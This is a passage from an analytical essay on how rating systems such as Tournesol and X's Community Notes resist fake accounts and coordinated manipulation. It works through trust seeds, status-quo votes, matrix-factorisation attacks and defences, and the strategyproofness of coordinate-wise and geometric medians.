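Promotion is harder. Under the same rule, free accounts alone can raise an unrated video only to 0.05. A trusted user who turns dishonest can do more by combining both sources of weight. The combined trust of that user and their fake accounts can approach 5, which permits an excess of 2.5. A total weight of 7.5 lifts an unrated video to a displayed score of 18, just below the threshold, and two such users could reach 31.

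Solidago also halves a rater's weight on any item they rate privately, because outsiders can't audit private ratings. But people may have good reasons for privacy. Hoang and colleagues mention users who fear retaliation for supporting a video that criticises their government or employer. These users can avoid the penalty only by rating publicly and risking retaliation.

### The test with untrustworthy users

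In the simulation that compared values of L, Hoang and colleagues also varied the chance that each of the 30 users was trustworthy, using 1%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, with 100 random seeds. The correlation between the final and true scores rose with the share of trustworthy users. They write that, for small L, the correlation was positive "even given a majority of trustworthy users". They probably meant "untrustworthy", since "even" makes no sense otherwise. As printed, the claim would be weak, because a plain average also does well when most raters are honest.

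The simulation tests the trust algorithm under easier conditions than a real attack would. All its seeds are trustworthy, and users vouch only for others of their own type, trustworthy or untrustworthy. No chain of vouches leads from a seed to an untrustworthy user, so every untrustworthy user has zero trust and can influence scores only through the allowance. The test therefore checks the allowance and the capped aggregation, but not what happens when a seed is corrupt or an honest user vouches for an untrustworthy one. The 1% setting also provides little evidence about resilience, because about three-quarters of groups of 30 would contain no trustworthy user.

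### Giving the status quo extra votes

Another approach is to accept that some accounts are fake and make it harder to change the status quo, meaning whatever stays in force if a vote changes nothing. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, by Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, sets two goals. Sybil safety means that fake voters can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and Sybil liveness means that genuine voters can change it even if the fake ones oppose the change.

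Without a status quo, a voting rule can do little. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* cites work by Conitzer and Yokoo on rules that give nobody a reason to create fake voters. Such rules follow a unanimous vote but can otherwise hardly respond to votes.

Requiring a supermajority to change the status quo can provide safety. Suppose 20 of 100 votes are fake. If half of the 80 genuine voters support a change and all the fake votes go to it, it gets 60 votes, so safety requires more than 60. In general, if a share σ of the votes is fake, a change needs more than (1 + σ)/2 of all votes. Genuine voters can reach that threshold on their own only if 1 − σ > (1 + σ)/2, so σ must be below one third. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) gives the same limit.

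Low turnout makes this harder, because all the fake accounts can vote while many genuine people stay at home. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (2020), Meir, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon add virtual votes for the status quo to make up for both problems. Let σ now be the fakes' share of all registered accounts, and μ the share that belongs to genuine people who don't vote. Both goals are achievable only if

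3σ + 2μ < 1

or, if the people who vote are a random sample of the genuine ones, 3σ + μ < 1. A later version, *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout*, describes the limit as tight and the mechanism as compatible with any voting rule.

The two conditions differ because of what genuine people who don't vote might want. For example, 1,000 accounts might consist of 100 fakes, 700 genuine voters and 200 genuine non-voters.

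| The 200 absent people | Virtual votes for the status quo | Votes needed for change |
|---|---|---|
| May all oppose the change | 300 | more than 550 |
| Would split like the genuine voters | 100 | more than 450 |

In the first row, a change needs the support of more than 450 of the 900 genuine people, plus enough votes to offset the 100 fakes. In the second, it needs the support of more than 350 of the 700 genuine voters, plus enough votes to offset the same 100 fakes.

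The method also works for scores. The site places the virtual votes at the current score, where they act as phantom votes, and takes the median of all the votes. Suppose an item's score is 5. Four of seven honest raters report 5, while the other three and two fake accounts report 8. The ordinary median is 8. With two virtual votes at 5, the score stays at 5, as most of the honest raters want.

On a rating site, though, almost everyone abstains on almost every item. The stricter condition fails whenever half the accounts are genuine people who haven't rated the item, as is normal on a site as sparse as Tournesol. The weaker condition is more useful because it requires only that fakes make up less than a third of an item's raters. But it assumes that raters are a random sample, whereas people choose what to rate. A small group of fakes can also easily exceed a third of the raters on an obscure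 item.

QrMed's phantoms also hold a score near a default, but they matter most when ratings are few. With L = 0.1, bringing an item to a score of 1 takes a net weight of 10, whether the item has 20 raters or 20,000. Virtual votes for the status quo still matter in a large crowd because their number increases with the number of suspected fakes. However, to choose how many to add, the site must estimate how many accounts are fake. Solidago doesn't require this estimate because it limits the total weight of untrusted accounts, however many there are.

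### Who chooses the trusted seeds

Critics can object that trusted seeds let the designer decide whose opinions matter. On Tournesol, the platform's managers choose the approved domains by hand. People with email addresses at universities and international organisations are better educated than most and probably share many views. They are also likely to vouch for people like themselves. If ten people with approved addresses and 300 outsiders without vouches rate a video, the outsiders hold 3 of the 13 units of weight, or 23%, although they are 97% of the raters.

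One reply is that a site has to treat some accounts as special. If it starts with no trusted seeds and judges accounts only by the pattern of vouches between them, an attacker can copy the whole honest network with fake accounts, vouch for vouch, and the site can't tell the copy from the original. Trusted seeds break this symmetry because the attacker can copy everything except the seeds' status. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* notes that Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that certain asymmetric reputation systems resist Sybil attacks.

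Tournesol's developers can also point out that a vouch states only that someone is a real person with one account, so a seed can vouch for people they disagree with. This would be less true if the platform let members vouch for one another's degrees or expertise, an idea in *Tournesol*.

The reply shows that some seeds are necessary, but it doesn't justify any particular list. A site could choose seeds from trade unions, local libraries and religious groups as well as universities, as long as each reliably gives only one address to each person. *Tournesol* leaves open how a community could govern the list securely, which is difficult because a vote on whom to trust also needs protection from fake voters. In the meantime, a site can recompute its scores with different seeds. If a video's score changes a lot when university addresses lose their special status, its recommendation depends heavily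 on the managers' choice of seeds.

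## Requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree

Community Notes scores a note using both its ratings and how the same people rated other notes, while QrMed uses only the ratings of the item it is scoring. In Community Notes, agreement between raters who usually disagree counts for far more than the same number of ratings from like-minded people, a design known as bridging. Tournesol's 20th percentile also favours consensus, but it depends only on how many raters object, whichever camp they belong to.

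### How the model splits a rating

X codes a "Helpful" rating as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. For rater u and note n, the algorithm predicts

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the global mean, iᵤ is the rater's intercept (how generous they are), and iₙ is the note's intercept, which is its score. The positions fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on the same line. When both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive, and the model predicts a higher rating because of the rater's viewpoint.

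The model has no data on raters' beliefs, but if two groups keep disagreeing, it predicts their ratings better by placing them on opposite sides of zero on a line. According to Selvam and colleagues, this line usually matches political orientation. The technique is called matrix factorisation because it approximates a huge table of ratings using a few numbers for each row and column. Film sites use it to predict what a customer will enjoy, and Community Notes uses it to find each note's intercept.

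The algorithm chooses all these numbers together by minimising the sum of squared prediction errors plus penalties on the squares of the intercepts and positions, which keep those numbers small. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty rates as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for positions. Because the rate for intercepts is five times higher, the model explains ratings by viewpoint where it can. A note qualifies for publication if its intercept is above 0.40 and its position is between −0.5 and 0.5.

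### Eight ratings from one side or from both

Suppose every rater has a position of +1 or −1. In X's data, the global mean is about 0.17 and the average rater intercept is 0.17. Subtracting both from a Helpful rating leaves 0.66, and subtracting them from a Not Helpful rating leaves −0.34. If the raters' positions and intercepts stay fixed, scoring a note means fitting a line to these remainders, with the raters' positions on the horizontal axis. The slope is the note's position, and the height of the line at zero is the note's intercept.

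| Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Note position | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Helpful | none | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 4 Helpful | 4 Not Helpful | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 7 Helpful | 1 Helpful | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 4 Helpful | 4 Helpful | 0 | 0.57 |

In the first row, the model could fit the eight ratings by raising the whole line or by tilting it. Tilting incurs a smaller penalty, so the model attributes most of the support to the note's position. In the last row, any tilt that improved the fit on one side would worsen it on the other, so the model attributes the support to the intercept and the note passes.

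Adding more raters at +1 doesn't change the first row. The intercept is 0.66 / 6.15 = 0.11 whether there are eight supporters or eight thousand, so plain vote-stuffing fails. With a median, a large enough group of raters can always determine the result.

In the third row, one Helpful rating from the other side lifts the intercept from 0.11 to 0.50. The algorithm has this weakness because it has nothing like the cap L that limits a rater under QrMed. A note also doesn't always need support from both sides. Eight Helpful ratings from raters at +0.3 would give an intercept of 0.41, because the model treats people near the middle as almost neutral. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model also treats newcomers as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint.

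The table scales the penalties to each note's own number of ratings, but X scales them to the average number per note. This keeps the intercept of a note with few ratings closer to zero, much as the spring does in QrMed. With an average of 69 ratings per note, the eight supporters in the last row would produce an intercept of only 0.29, and the note would need sixteen supporters, split evenly, to pass. If all the supporters were at +1, the intercept still couldn't rise above 0.11.

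Meta started with X's algorithm and has since changed it. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) describes a score that combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus". The helpfulness measure is the number of Helpful ratings from people who have rated a minimum number of notes. One side can raise that number without the other side's support, so protection against vote-stuffing has to come from the consensus measure.

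### Fabricating agreement

A rater's position depends on their past ratings, so someone who runs several accounts can make them appear to have opposing views by rating differently from each. When the accounts then all praise the same note, the algorithm wrongly counts this as agreement between raters who usually disagree.

Selvam and colleagues tested the idea offline on X's data from January 2025. Their simulated accounts reached positions from about −0.4 to 0.4. For each note less than two weeks old, whose status could still change, they then estimated how many extra ratings would raise its intercept above 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

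| Notes with an intercept below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated unhelpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% comes from the wider range. Real raters occupy that range, but the simulated accounts didn't reach its ends, so 7.0% is the better estimate of what those accounts could have achieved. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected were vulnerable. The attack works best on mediocre notes already near the threshold, and some of these remained vulnerable even with many ratings.

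These figures apply only to the matrix factorisation. X's extra safeguards make manipulation harder, and publishing a bad note exposes it to new raters, who may vote it back down. On the other hand, the researchers added ratings one at a time, choosing the most effective each time, so a better search might find a smaller set that works.

A few hostile ratings can also remove many published notes. X protects them slightly by letting some keep their status until their intercept falls below 0.39.

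### When "Not Helpful" raises the score

The same analysis found a stranger problem. Suppose eight raters at −0.5 all rate a note Helpful. With the penalties used in the first table, the note's intercept is 0.28. Then a ninth rater, at −1, also rates it Helpful.

| Ninth rater's rating | Note position | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | −0.50 | 0.33 |
| Not Helpful | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Disapproval helps the note more than approval does. The first eight ratings suggest that the note appeals to the negative side. A bad rating from someone farther out on that side contradicts this, so the line tilts the other way and its height at zero rises. With X's scaling of the penalties, the effect disappears with eight raters but returns with eighty.

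This can happen when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is farther out on the same side. The method therefore isn't strategyproof, since a rater who wants the note published can do better by rating it negatively. Selvam and colleagues expect this to be a manipulator's best choice only in rare cases. Fageot and colleagues found a similar fault in models that learn from comparisons, where preferring an item can lower its score.

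### Burying helpful notes

Keeping a good note hidden takes less planning, because disagreement is enough. To measure this danger, Truong and colleagues simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes whose true helpfulness they knew, then ran X's published code on the simulated ratings. They matched the simulation to the mix of ratings and the uneven activity in X's data.

Sparse ratings kept the algorithm from publishing many helpful notes even when every rater was honest. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With realistically sparse ratings, it failed to publish 30–40% even in the easiest case, where raters were honest, weren't polarised and didn't favour notes from their own side.

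The researchers then added bad raters who behaved normally except that they voted down notes good enough to publish. When these made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes, and the bad raters didn't need to coordinate to cause this.

X tries to filter out bad raters by dropping anyone whose ratings match the status that notes eventually receive less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, the filter removed most bad raters while they were few. Once they made up around 12% of raters, it stopped catching them, because they had shifted the consensus so far that their ratings looked accurate.

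In a separate test, bad raters attacked only the helpful notes on one side. They began to affect these notes when they made up 5% of all raters, and suppressed every one when they made up 20%. The publication rate for notes on the targeted side fell from about 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised, or when raters chose notes mainly from one side, the share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the targets fell as low as 5%.

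Five per cent of the 1.3 million people who had rated notes by December 2025 would be 65,000 people. The simulated attackers spread their ratings across the site like everyone else, so with about 92 ratings per note, a share of 5–20% amounts to roughly 5 to 18 hostile ratings on each target. A group that concentrated on a few notes could supply that many with far fewer accounts. This fits the finding that a handful of ratings can bring down many published notes.

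The simulation makes the same assumptions as the algorithm, including that raters disagree along a single dimension. Real raters may be harder to model, which would raise the error rates. But real attackers may be less persistent than the simulated ones, who vote down good notes at every opportunity.

### Evidence from real raters

On X, a few raters already have a great deal of influence, even without any sign of coordination. Nudo and colleagues reran the scoring code without the ratings of the ten most active raters. Of 152,565 published notes, 4,587 (about 3%) lost that status, and another 7,768 notes were no longer rated "Not Helpful". When they removed the 10,000 most active raters, the set of notes rated "Not Helpful" overlapped with the original set by only 69%. Those 10,000 are about 0.8% of all raters (the paper's figure of 0.007% is about a hundred times too small).

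The busiest tenth of raters were also the most polarised. The researchers inferred each person's leaning from how they rated notes on posts by Republican and Democratic accounts. Deleting prolific raters removes a lot of information along with the partisanship, so the test would be easier to interpret if compared with deleting the same number of ratings at random. Still, ten people can affect thousands of notes despite the requirement for agreement.

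Publishing a note changes how people rate it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their "Helpful" status, and X stopped displaying them. The number of ratings jumped at publication, by 17% for notes that kept their status and by 90% for notes that later lost it.

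In the four hours before and after publication, 26.5% of ratings came from people whose past ratings resembled the note writer's, and 7.9% came from people with opposing rating histories. After publication, the first group rated the notes more favorably and the second group less favorably. When the researchers excluded the second group's ratings and reran the algorithm, the intercepts of vanished notes rose the most.

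Chuai and colleagues argue that polarised or strategic rating explains most disappearances better than poor quality does, since earlier studies found that published notes are generally good. The rerun is weaker evidence than it appears, because removing a note's opponents will always make its support look broader. Some notes may have passed because their early raters happened to favour them, then lost their status once more people saw them. The data also can't distinguish coordination from ordinary partisan disagreement.

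The news site Indicator has found what looks more like coordinated manipulation. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts repeatedly defended tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. They posted notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and voted down 97% of the corrective notes on the same tweets. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

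An unusually high share of the visible corrections on 84 tweets later disappeared. Indicator thinks this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. It doesn't know who ran the accounts, and some of their objections were reasonable. Other Conservative supporters presumably disliked the same notes, so the five accounts may not be solely responsible for their removal. The repeated wording and shared targets are good evidence that the accounts coordinated, but weaker evidence of how much effect they had.

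### When one side won't agree

Honest disagreement among raters can block a note as effectively as an attack. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes included none for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. A news agency's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before Pratt's. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

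Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) counts more than 50 notes correcting the claim. They had plenty of ratings, but none reached consensus. They correspond to the note in the toy model that four people on one side rate Helpful and four on the other rate Not Helpful. That note scores 0.14 whether the raters disagree about taste or about a public vote count.

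IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that in October the media watchdog NewsGuard examined 189 posts containing false election claims and found notes on only 13. These figures don't explain why coverage was low. Some posts may have had no proposed note, and others may have had notes still waiting for ratings.

Lowering the threshold would get more of the accurate notes on divisive subjects published, but it would also help partisan notes and make agreement easier to fake. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases because it has data only on who agreed, not on whether the note is true.

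### What an attack costs

Selvam and colleagues estimate the price of manipulating one note as

cost = m + n × a × c + n × v

where m is the one-off cost of analysing X's public data, n is the number of ratings needed, a is the number of accounts needed per rating, c is the cost of an account and v is the cost of casting a rating. The first term is almost zero. An account costs about $3 a month, mainly for a phone number, and a rating takes about five cents' worth of someone's time. Ten ratings from ten accounts therefore cost $30.50, nearly all of it for the accounts.

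The estimate is a rough lower bound for a single attack. It includes only one month of phone service, though X requires accounts to be six months old, and it leaves out the effort of avoiding detection. But attackers who reuse their accounts can spread the cost over many notes.

Most ways of making manipulation harder also affect honest people. Stricter identity checks exclude some of them, and tests to keep out bots slow everyone down. Keeping the ratings secret would make manipulation harder to plan, but outsiders could no longer audit the system. Several of the studies in this section depended on the ratings being public.

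Meta's Oversight Board has warned that AI makes it easier to create and run networks of accounts that could manipulate notes, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. AI would reduce the labour more than the phone costs, so checks on accounts would matter even more.

### Defences and their side effects

X adds several safeguards to the matrix factorisation. The side effects in the last column follow from how each one works.

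| Safeguard | What it catches | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings | The same accounts working together on many notes | Honest people with the same interests can look coordinated |
| Rescoring without the most active 0.1% of raters | Notes that depend on a few prolific people | Affected notes have to wait for more ratings |
| Requiring at least four Helpful ratings from each side | One-sided support and the "Not Helpful" trick above | Notes with few ratings wait longer |
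| Rescoring with solicited ratings only | Accounts that seek out a target | Depends on enough people responding to requests |

Detecting coordinated groups by their rating patterns works best against repeated attacks, because reused accounts leave a pattern. It is less likely to catch a group that acts only once. Ordinary raters can also produce a similar pattern, since they often rate notes on the same authors' posts. Requiring support from both sides does little against fabricated agreement, because the fake ratings already appear to come from both sides.

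Manipulators can target a note because people choose what to rate. Soliciting ratings takes away that choice. If only a random 1% of accounts could rate each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts to get one into the sample. Ten ratings would take 1,000 accounts and cost about $3,000 instead of $30.

Used alone, a 1% sample would be useless on a sparse platform, because with 75 ratings per note, most notes would be left with one rating or none. X therefore lets everyone rate as before, but also asks people for ratings through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. It recomputes each note's score from the solicited ratings and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the original. The hundredfold increase was calculated for a 1% sample, not measured on X's version. When few people respond, the second score will be noisy, and X must either block some good notes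 by accident or tolerate larger differences between the scores.

The last three safeguards can delay or withhold a note that looks too popular, but they also can't restore one that hostile raters have suppressed. Only the search for coordinated accounts can do that, by discarding the hostile ratings. The defences are therefore strongest against false promotion, but the clearest real case, in the UK election, involved suppression. The defences also add delay to a system that is already slow. Truong and colleagues cite an average wait of 26 hours before publication, by which time most people who will see a post have seen it.

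### Giving more weight to informative raters

Once the standard model has allowed for generosity and viewpoint, it gives every rating equal influence on a note's score. Someone who flips a coin counts as much as someone who checks the sources. Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater, a quality sensitivity ρᵤ:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The standard model is the case in which everyone's ρ is 1. Let dᵤₙ be what remains of a rating after subtracting μ, the rater's intercept and the product of the positions. If the note's position stays fixed, its score becomes

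iₙ = Σ ρᵤdᵤₙ / (Σ ρᵤ² + λ)

where both sums cover the note's raters and λ is a small penalty. Suppose three raters' remainders are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4. Ignoring the penalty, equal sensitivities give a score of 0.27. If the third rater's sensitivity is only 0.5, the score is 1.0 / 2.25 = 0.44.

The algorithm learns sensitivity from a rater's whole history:

ρᵤ = max{0, (Σ dᵤₙiₙ + λ) / (Σ iₙ² + λ)}

The sums cover the notes that the rater has rated. A new rater's sensitivity starts at 1. If the rater's remainders rise and fall with the notes' scores, it stays near 1 or goes higher. If the two are unrelated, the first sum stays near zero and the sensitivity shrinks as the rater rates more notes.

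Trusting raters whose behaviour the model predicts well would be simpler, but it would reward partisans who always vote with one side, because they are very predictable. Goyal and colleagues found that this kind of weighting favoured the most extreme raters. If the model used more dimensions of viewpoint, most people would have rated too few notes to be placed on all of them. Selvam and colleagues also warn that the algorithm might then treat agreement across differences in humour or writing style as if it bridged a political divide.

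#### How it performed

The researchers used 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. They split each person's ratings in half at random and estimated sensitivity from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. Sensitivity therefore seems to be a real trait, but it is hard to measure in occasional raters, who make up most of the crowd.

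Their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on notes with many ratings. Since these notes have no true score, the test compared each model's early scores with its own later ones, so a model that settled quickly on the wrong answer would also do well.

The test of coordinated suppression used 100 groups of established raters, with each group drawn from one side. Every group gave "Not Helpful" ratings to well-rated notes from the other side. The table shows the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores.

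| Raters and targets per group | Standard model | With sensitivity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

Squaring makes the benefit look larger. In the best row, a typical score moved about 22% less, which is a useful improvement but leaves most of the attack's damage in place.

A third test used artificial ratings with known true scores, placed in the same cells as the real ratings. With 30% bad raters, using sensitivity cut the average squared error from 0.194 to 0.143. It ranked a good rater above a bad one about 96% of the time. The method should catch all the kinds of bad rater tested, which were partisans, raters who chose at random and raters who gave every note the same rating, but the test included none who tried to earn a high sensitivity first.

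A patient manipulator could rate most notes honestly and lie only about the few that matter. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving recent behaviour more weight. They also mention starting newcomers at 0 instead of 1, so that they have to earn influence. This would make new accounts less useful to an attacker, but notes would take longer to reach a reliable score.

On real data, the changes in weight are modest. The median sensitivity is 1.01, and the 1st percentile is 0.48. A looser penalty would let the model cut bad raters' influence further, but it would also give raters more reason to game their sensitivity. Sensitivity depends on a rater's own reports, unlike the fixed weights that keep a median strategyproof, so a rater can gain future influence by rating with the emerging consensus.

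The researchers reply that the model doesn't penalize political dissent, because raters' positions account for it. Sensitivity was almost unrelated to how extreme a rater's position was. But an expert who spots an error that everyone else misses may lose influence until others notice it too. A large enough coalition could also shift the scores that the model compares every rater with, as the bad raters did when they overwhelmed X's filter in the simulation by Truong and colleagues.

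## Aggregating ratings that have several dimensions

Many sites ask raters for more than one score per item. *Tournesol* lists ten criteria on which contributors could rate a video in 2021. Only one, whether the video should be widely recommended, appeared by default. The other nine, which included whether the video was entertaining and whether a layperson could follow it, were optional. A rating on several criteria is a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and the site has to combine the raters' vectors into one.

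The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each criterion separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the rating vectors. With a single criterion, both are the ordinary median.

### A separate median for each criterion

If three raters give an item (2, 9), (5, 4) and (7, 6), the coordinate-wise median is (5, 6). Since the median of each criterion is strategyproof, no rater can gain by lying, provided their preferences are separable, meaning that the score a rater wants on one criterion doesn't depend on the item's scores on the others.

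Suppose five residents vote on how much their town should spend on buses and on trains, and the town uses the median vote for each. One resident wants to spend 5 on each. The other four all vote 8 for trains, so trains get 8 whatever this resident reports. Given that, the resident would rather spend only 3.5 on buses. If the others vote 2, 3, 6 and 7 for buses, the resident can lower the median from 5 to 3.5 by reporting 3.5 instead of 5. Lying helps because the resident's preferences aren't separable, which means that the amount they want to spend on buses depends on the amount spent on trains.

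Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, studied rules that choose a vector whenever every rater wants it. They proved that if raters can have any separable preferences with a single best point, every strategyproof rule of this kind consists of a separate strategyproof rule for each criterion. If preferences can link the criteria even slightly, only dictatorships are strategyproof.

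Much of the later theory assumes that raters want only to minimize the straight-line distance between the result and their own vector. Under this assumption, Kim and Roush proved in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984) that with two criteria, every continuous strategyproof rule that treats raters equally is a coordinate-wise median along some pair of axes, possibly with phantom votes. Jia extended this to any number of criteria in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026), under extra conditions such as a limit on how far one rater can move the result.

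The designer still has to choose the axes, and that choice can change the result. For raters at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1). If the site instead takes the medians of the two scores' sum and difference, it gets 3 and 0, which correspond to (1.5, 1.5). Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi point out that majority voting issue by issue also produces the coordinate-wise median, so whoever defines the issues can influence the outcome.

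A site could draw the axes at random, independently of the ratings. Song (2026) notes in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* that this keeps the rule strategyproof for individual raters. But this guarantee relies on the straight-line assumption. A random axis might mix accuracy with entertainment value, and a rater who cares more about accuracy could then gain by lying.

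### A result that nobody wants

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, give an example with three raters at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Suppose each wants to spend all of a shared budget on a different project. For each project, two of the three raters want to spend nothing, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and none of the budget is spent. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which splits the budget evenly.

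The origin isn't a weighted average of the raters' vectors, since every such average adds up to the whole budget. All three raters would prefer the even split, which is 0.82 from each of their vectors, to the origin, which is 1 away. Kim and Roush found that with three or more criteria, rules of this kind can't always avoid results that everyone would like to change.

Coalitions can exploit this. If the first two raters both report (1/2, 1/2, 0), the coordinate-wise median moves to that point, which is only 0.71 from each of their true ratings. With one criterion, the members of a coalition can't all gain by lying when ratings are aggregated by the median.

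The coordinate-wise median can only be so inefficient, though. In the budget example, the total distance to the raters is 3, or 22% more than the geometric median's 2.45. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, calculated the worst case for two criteria and an odd number n of raters:

coordinate-wise total / smallest possible total = √2 × √(n² + 1) / (n + 1)

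This is 1.12 for three raters and approaches 1.41 as n grows. *Strategyproof Facility Location for Three Agents on a Circle* (Meir, 2019) gave an upper bound of √D for D criteria, which would allow a large loss when D is large. Jia cites a much better bound of about 1.55 for any number of criteria from *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* (Gravin and Jia, 2025). Jia also proved that with at least three raters, no other strategyproof rule that treats raters equally has a better worst case.

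### Pulls in balance

The geometric median of vectors θ₁ to θ_N is the point z that minimises

‖z − θ₁‖ + … + ‖z − θ_N‖

where ‖x‖ is the straight-line length of x. It works like the bead in the description of QrMed, but without the spring and free to move in every direction. The bead rests where the raters' unit pulls cancel, or on one rater's vector if the others' combined pull there is no more than 1.

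This is why the result always stays within the range that the raters span. At any point outside that range, every rater pulls at least partly back towards the range, so the pulls can't cancel.

The geometric median doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it does depend on units. If a site doubles everyone's scores on one criterion, computes the geometric median and then halves the median's score on that criterion, the result can change, whereas the coordinate-wise median would stay the same. A site that uses the geometric median therefore has to decide, for example, how many points of accuracy are worth one point of entertainment.

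A colluding minority can't move the geometric median arbitrarily far. Suppose T honest raters have a geometric median g, and the farthest of them is at a distance Δ from it. If S colluders join them and S is smaller than T, El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the new result stays within

Δ / √(1 − S²/T²)

of g. From a point at distance r from g, with r greater than Δ, each honest rater pulls back towards g with a force of at least √(1 − Δ²/r²). The colluders can pull away with a total force of at most S, which isn't enough once r exceeds the bound.

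| Colluders per 100 honest raters | Farthest possible result from g |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 Δ |
| 50 | 1.15 Δ |
| 90 | 2.29 Δ |
| 99 | 7.09 Δ |

The guarantee is weak if even one honest rater is far from the rest, because Δ is then large. It also applies only to a single aggregation. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves that even when a geometric median combines the updates at every training step, a minority of bad data can steer a large enough linear model to any target.

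### How much a lie can gain

Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median isn't strategyproof even for raters who only care about straight-line distance. A rater can misreport to change the direction of their pull on the result, though not its strength.

Suppose one rater is at (0, 0), another is at (1,000,000, 0), and a third honestly wants (0, 3.46). Three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120° apart. Anywhere near the first and third raters, the second pulls almost exactly to the right, so if the third reports their true preference, the result is at about (1, 1.73).

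| Third rater's report | Result | Distance from (0, 3.46) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3.46), honest | (1, 1.73) | 2.00 |
| (0, 5.20) | (1.5, 2.60) | 1.73 |

Exaggerating the second score brings the result closer to the rater's target by a factor of 1.15. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategyproof if the honest result is never more than 1 + α times as far from a rater's target as the best result the rater could get by lying. An ordinary strategyproof rule has α = 0. This example shows that the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any α much below 0.15.

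No finite α works. The proof places equal groups of raters at (X, 1), (X, −1), (−X, 1) and (−X, −1). If the groups are large enough, another rater with a carefully chosen target can gain by a factor of at least (1 + X²) / (8X), which is about 10 when X is 80 and about 100 when X is 800.

A large factor shows that honesty isn't the best strategy, but the amount gained may be too small to justify the effort of working out the best lie. With V other raters, the result in the proof when the rater is honest is already within 1/V^1.5 of the target, so dividing that distance by ten changes the result very little. The targets that allow such large factors are also rare.

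### The bound for a large crowd

To describe more typical cases, El-Mhamdi and colleagues suppose that the other raters' vectors come independently from one smooth distribution with at least five dimensions. A rule is asymptotically α-strategyproof if, with enough raters, the gain factor is very likely to stay below 1 + α, plus any small margin chosen in advance. They prove that the geometric median meets this definition with

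α = SKEW(H) = max over x ≠ 0 of ‖x‖ ‖Hx‖ / (xᵀHx) − 1

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average distance to the raters at the crowd's geometric median. If the result moves from the median by a small vector x, the crowd pulls it back with an average force of about Hx. The fraction in the formula is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between x and Hx. If the pull is equally strong whichever way the result moves, the angle is always zero and nobody can gain by lying, but if the pull is stronger in some directions than in others, the angle can be large.

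Let Λ be the crowd's resistance in its most resistant direction divided by that in its least resistant one (the ratio of H's largest and smallest eigenvalues). For two dimensions, the paper shows that

1 + SKEW(H) = (1 + Λ) / (2√Λ)

For more dimensions, it gives this only as a lower bound, with Λ as the upper bound, but the equation still holds. If a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H, then ‖Hx‖² + ab‖x‖² ≤ (a + b)xᵀHx, and the left side is at least 2√(ab) ‖x‖ ‖Hx‖.

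| Λ | Largest gain factor in a large crowd |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
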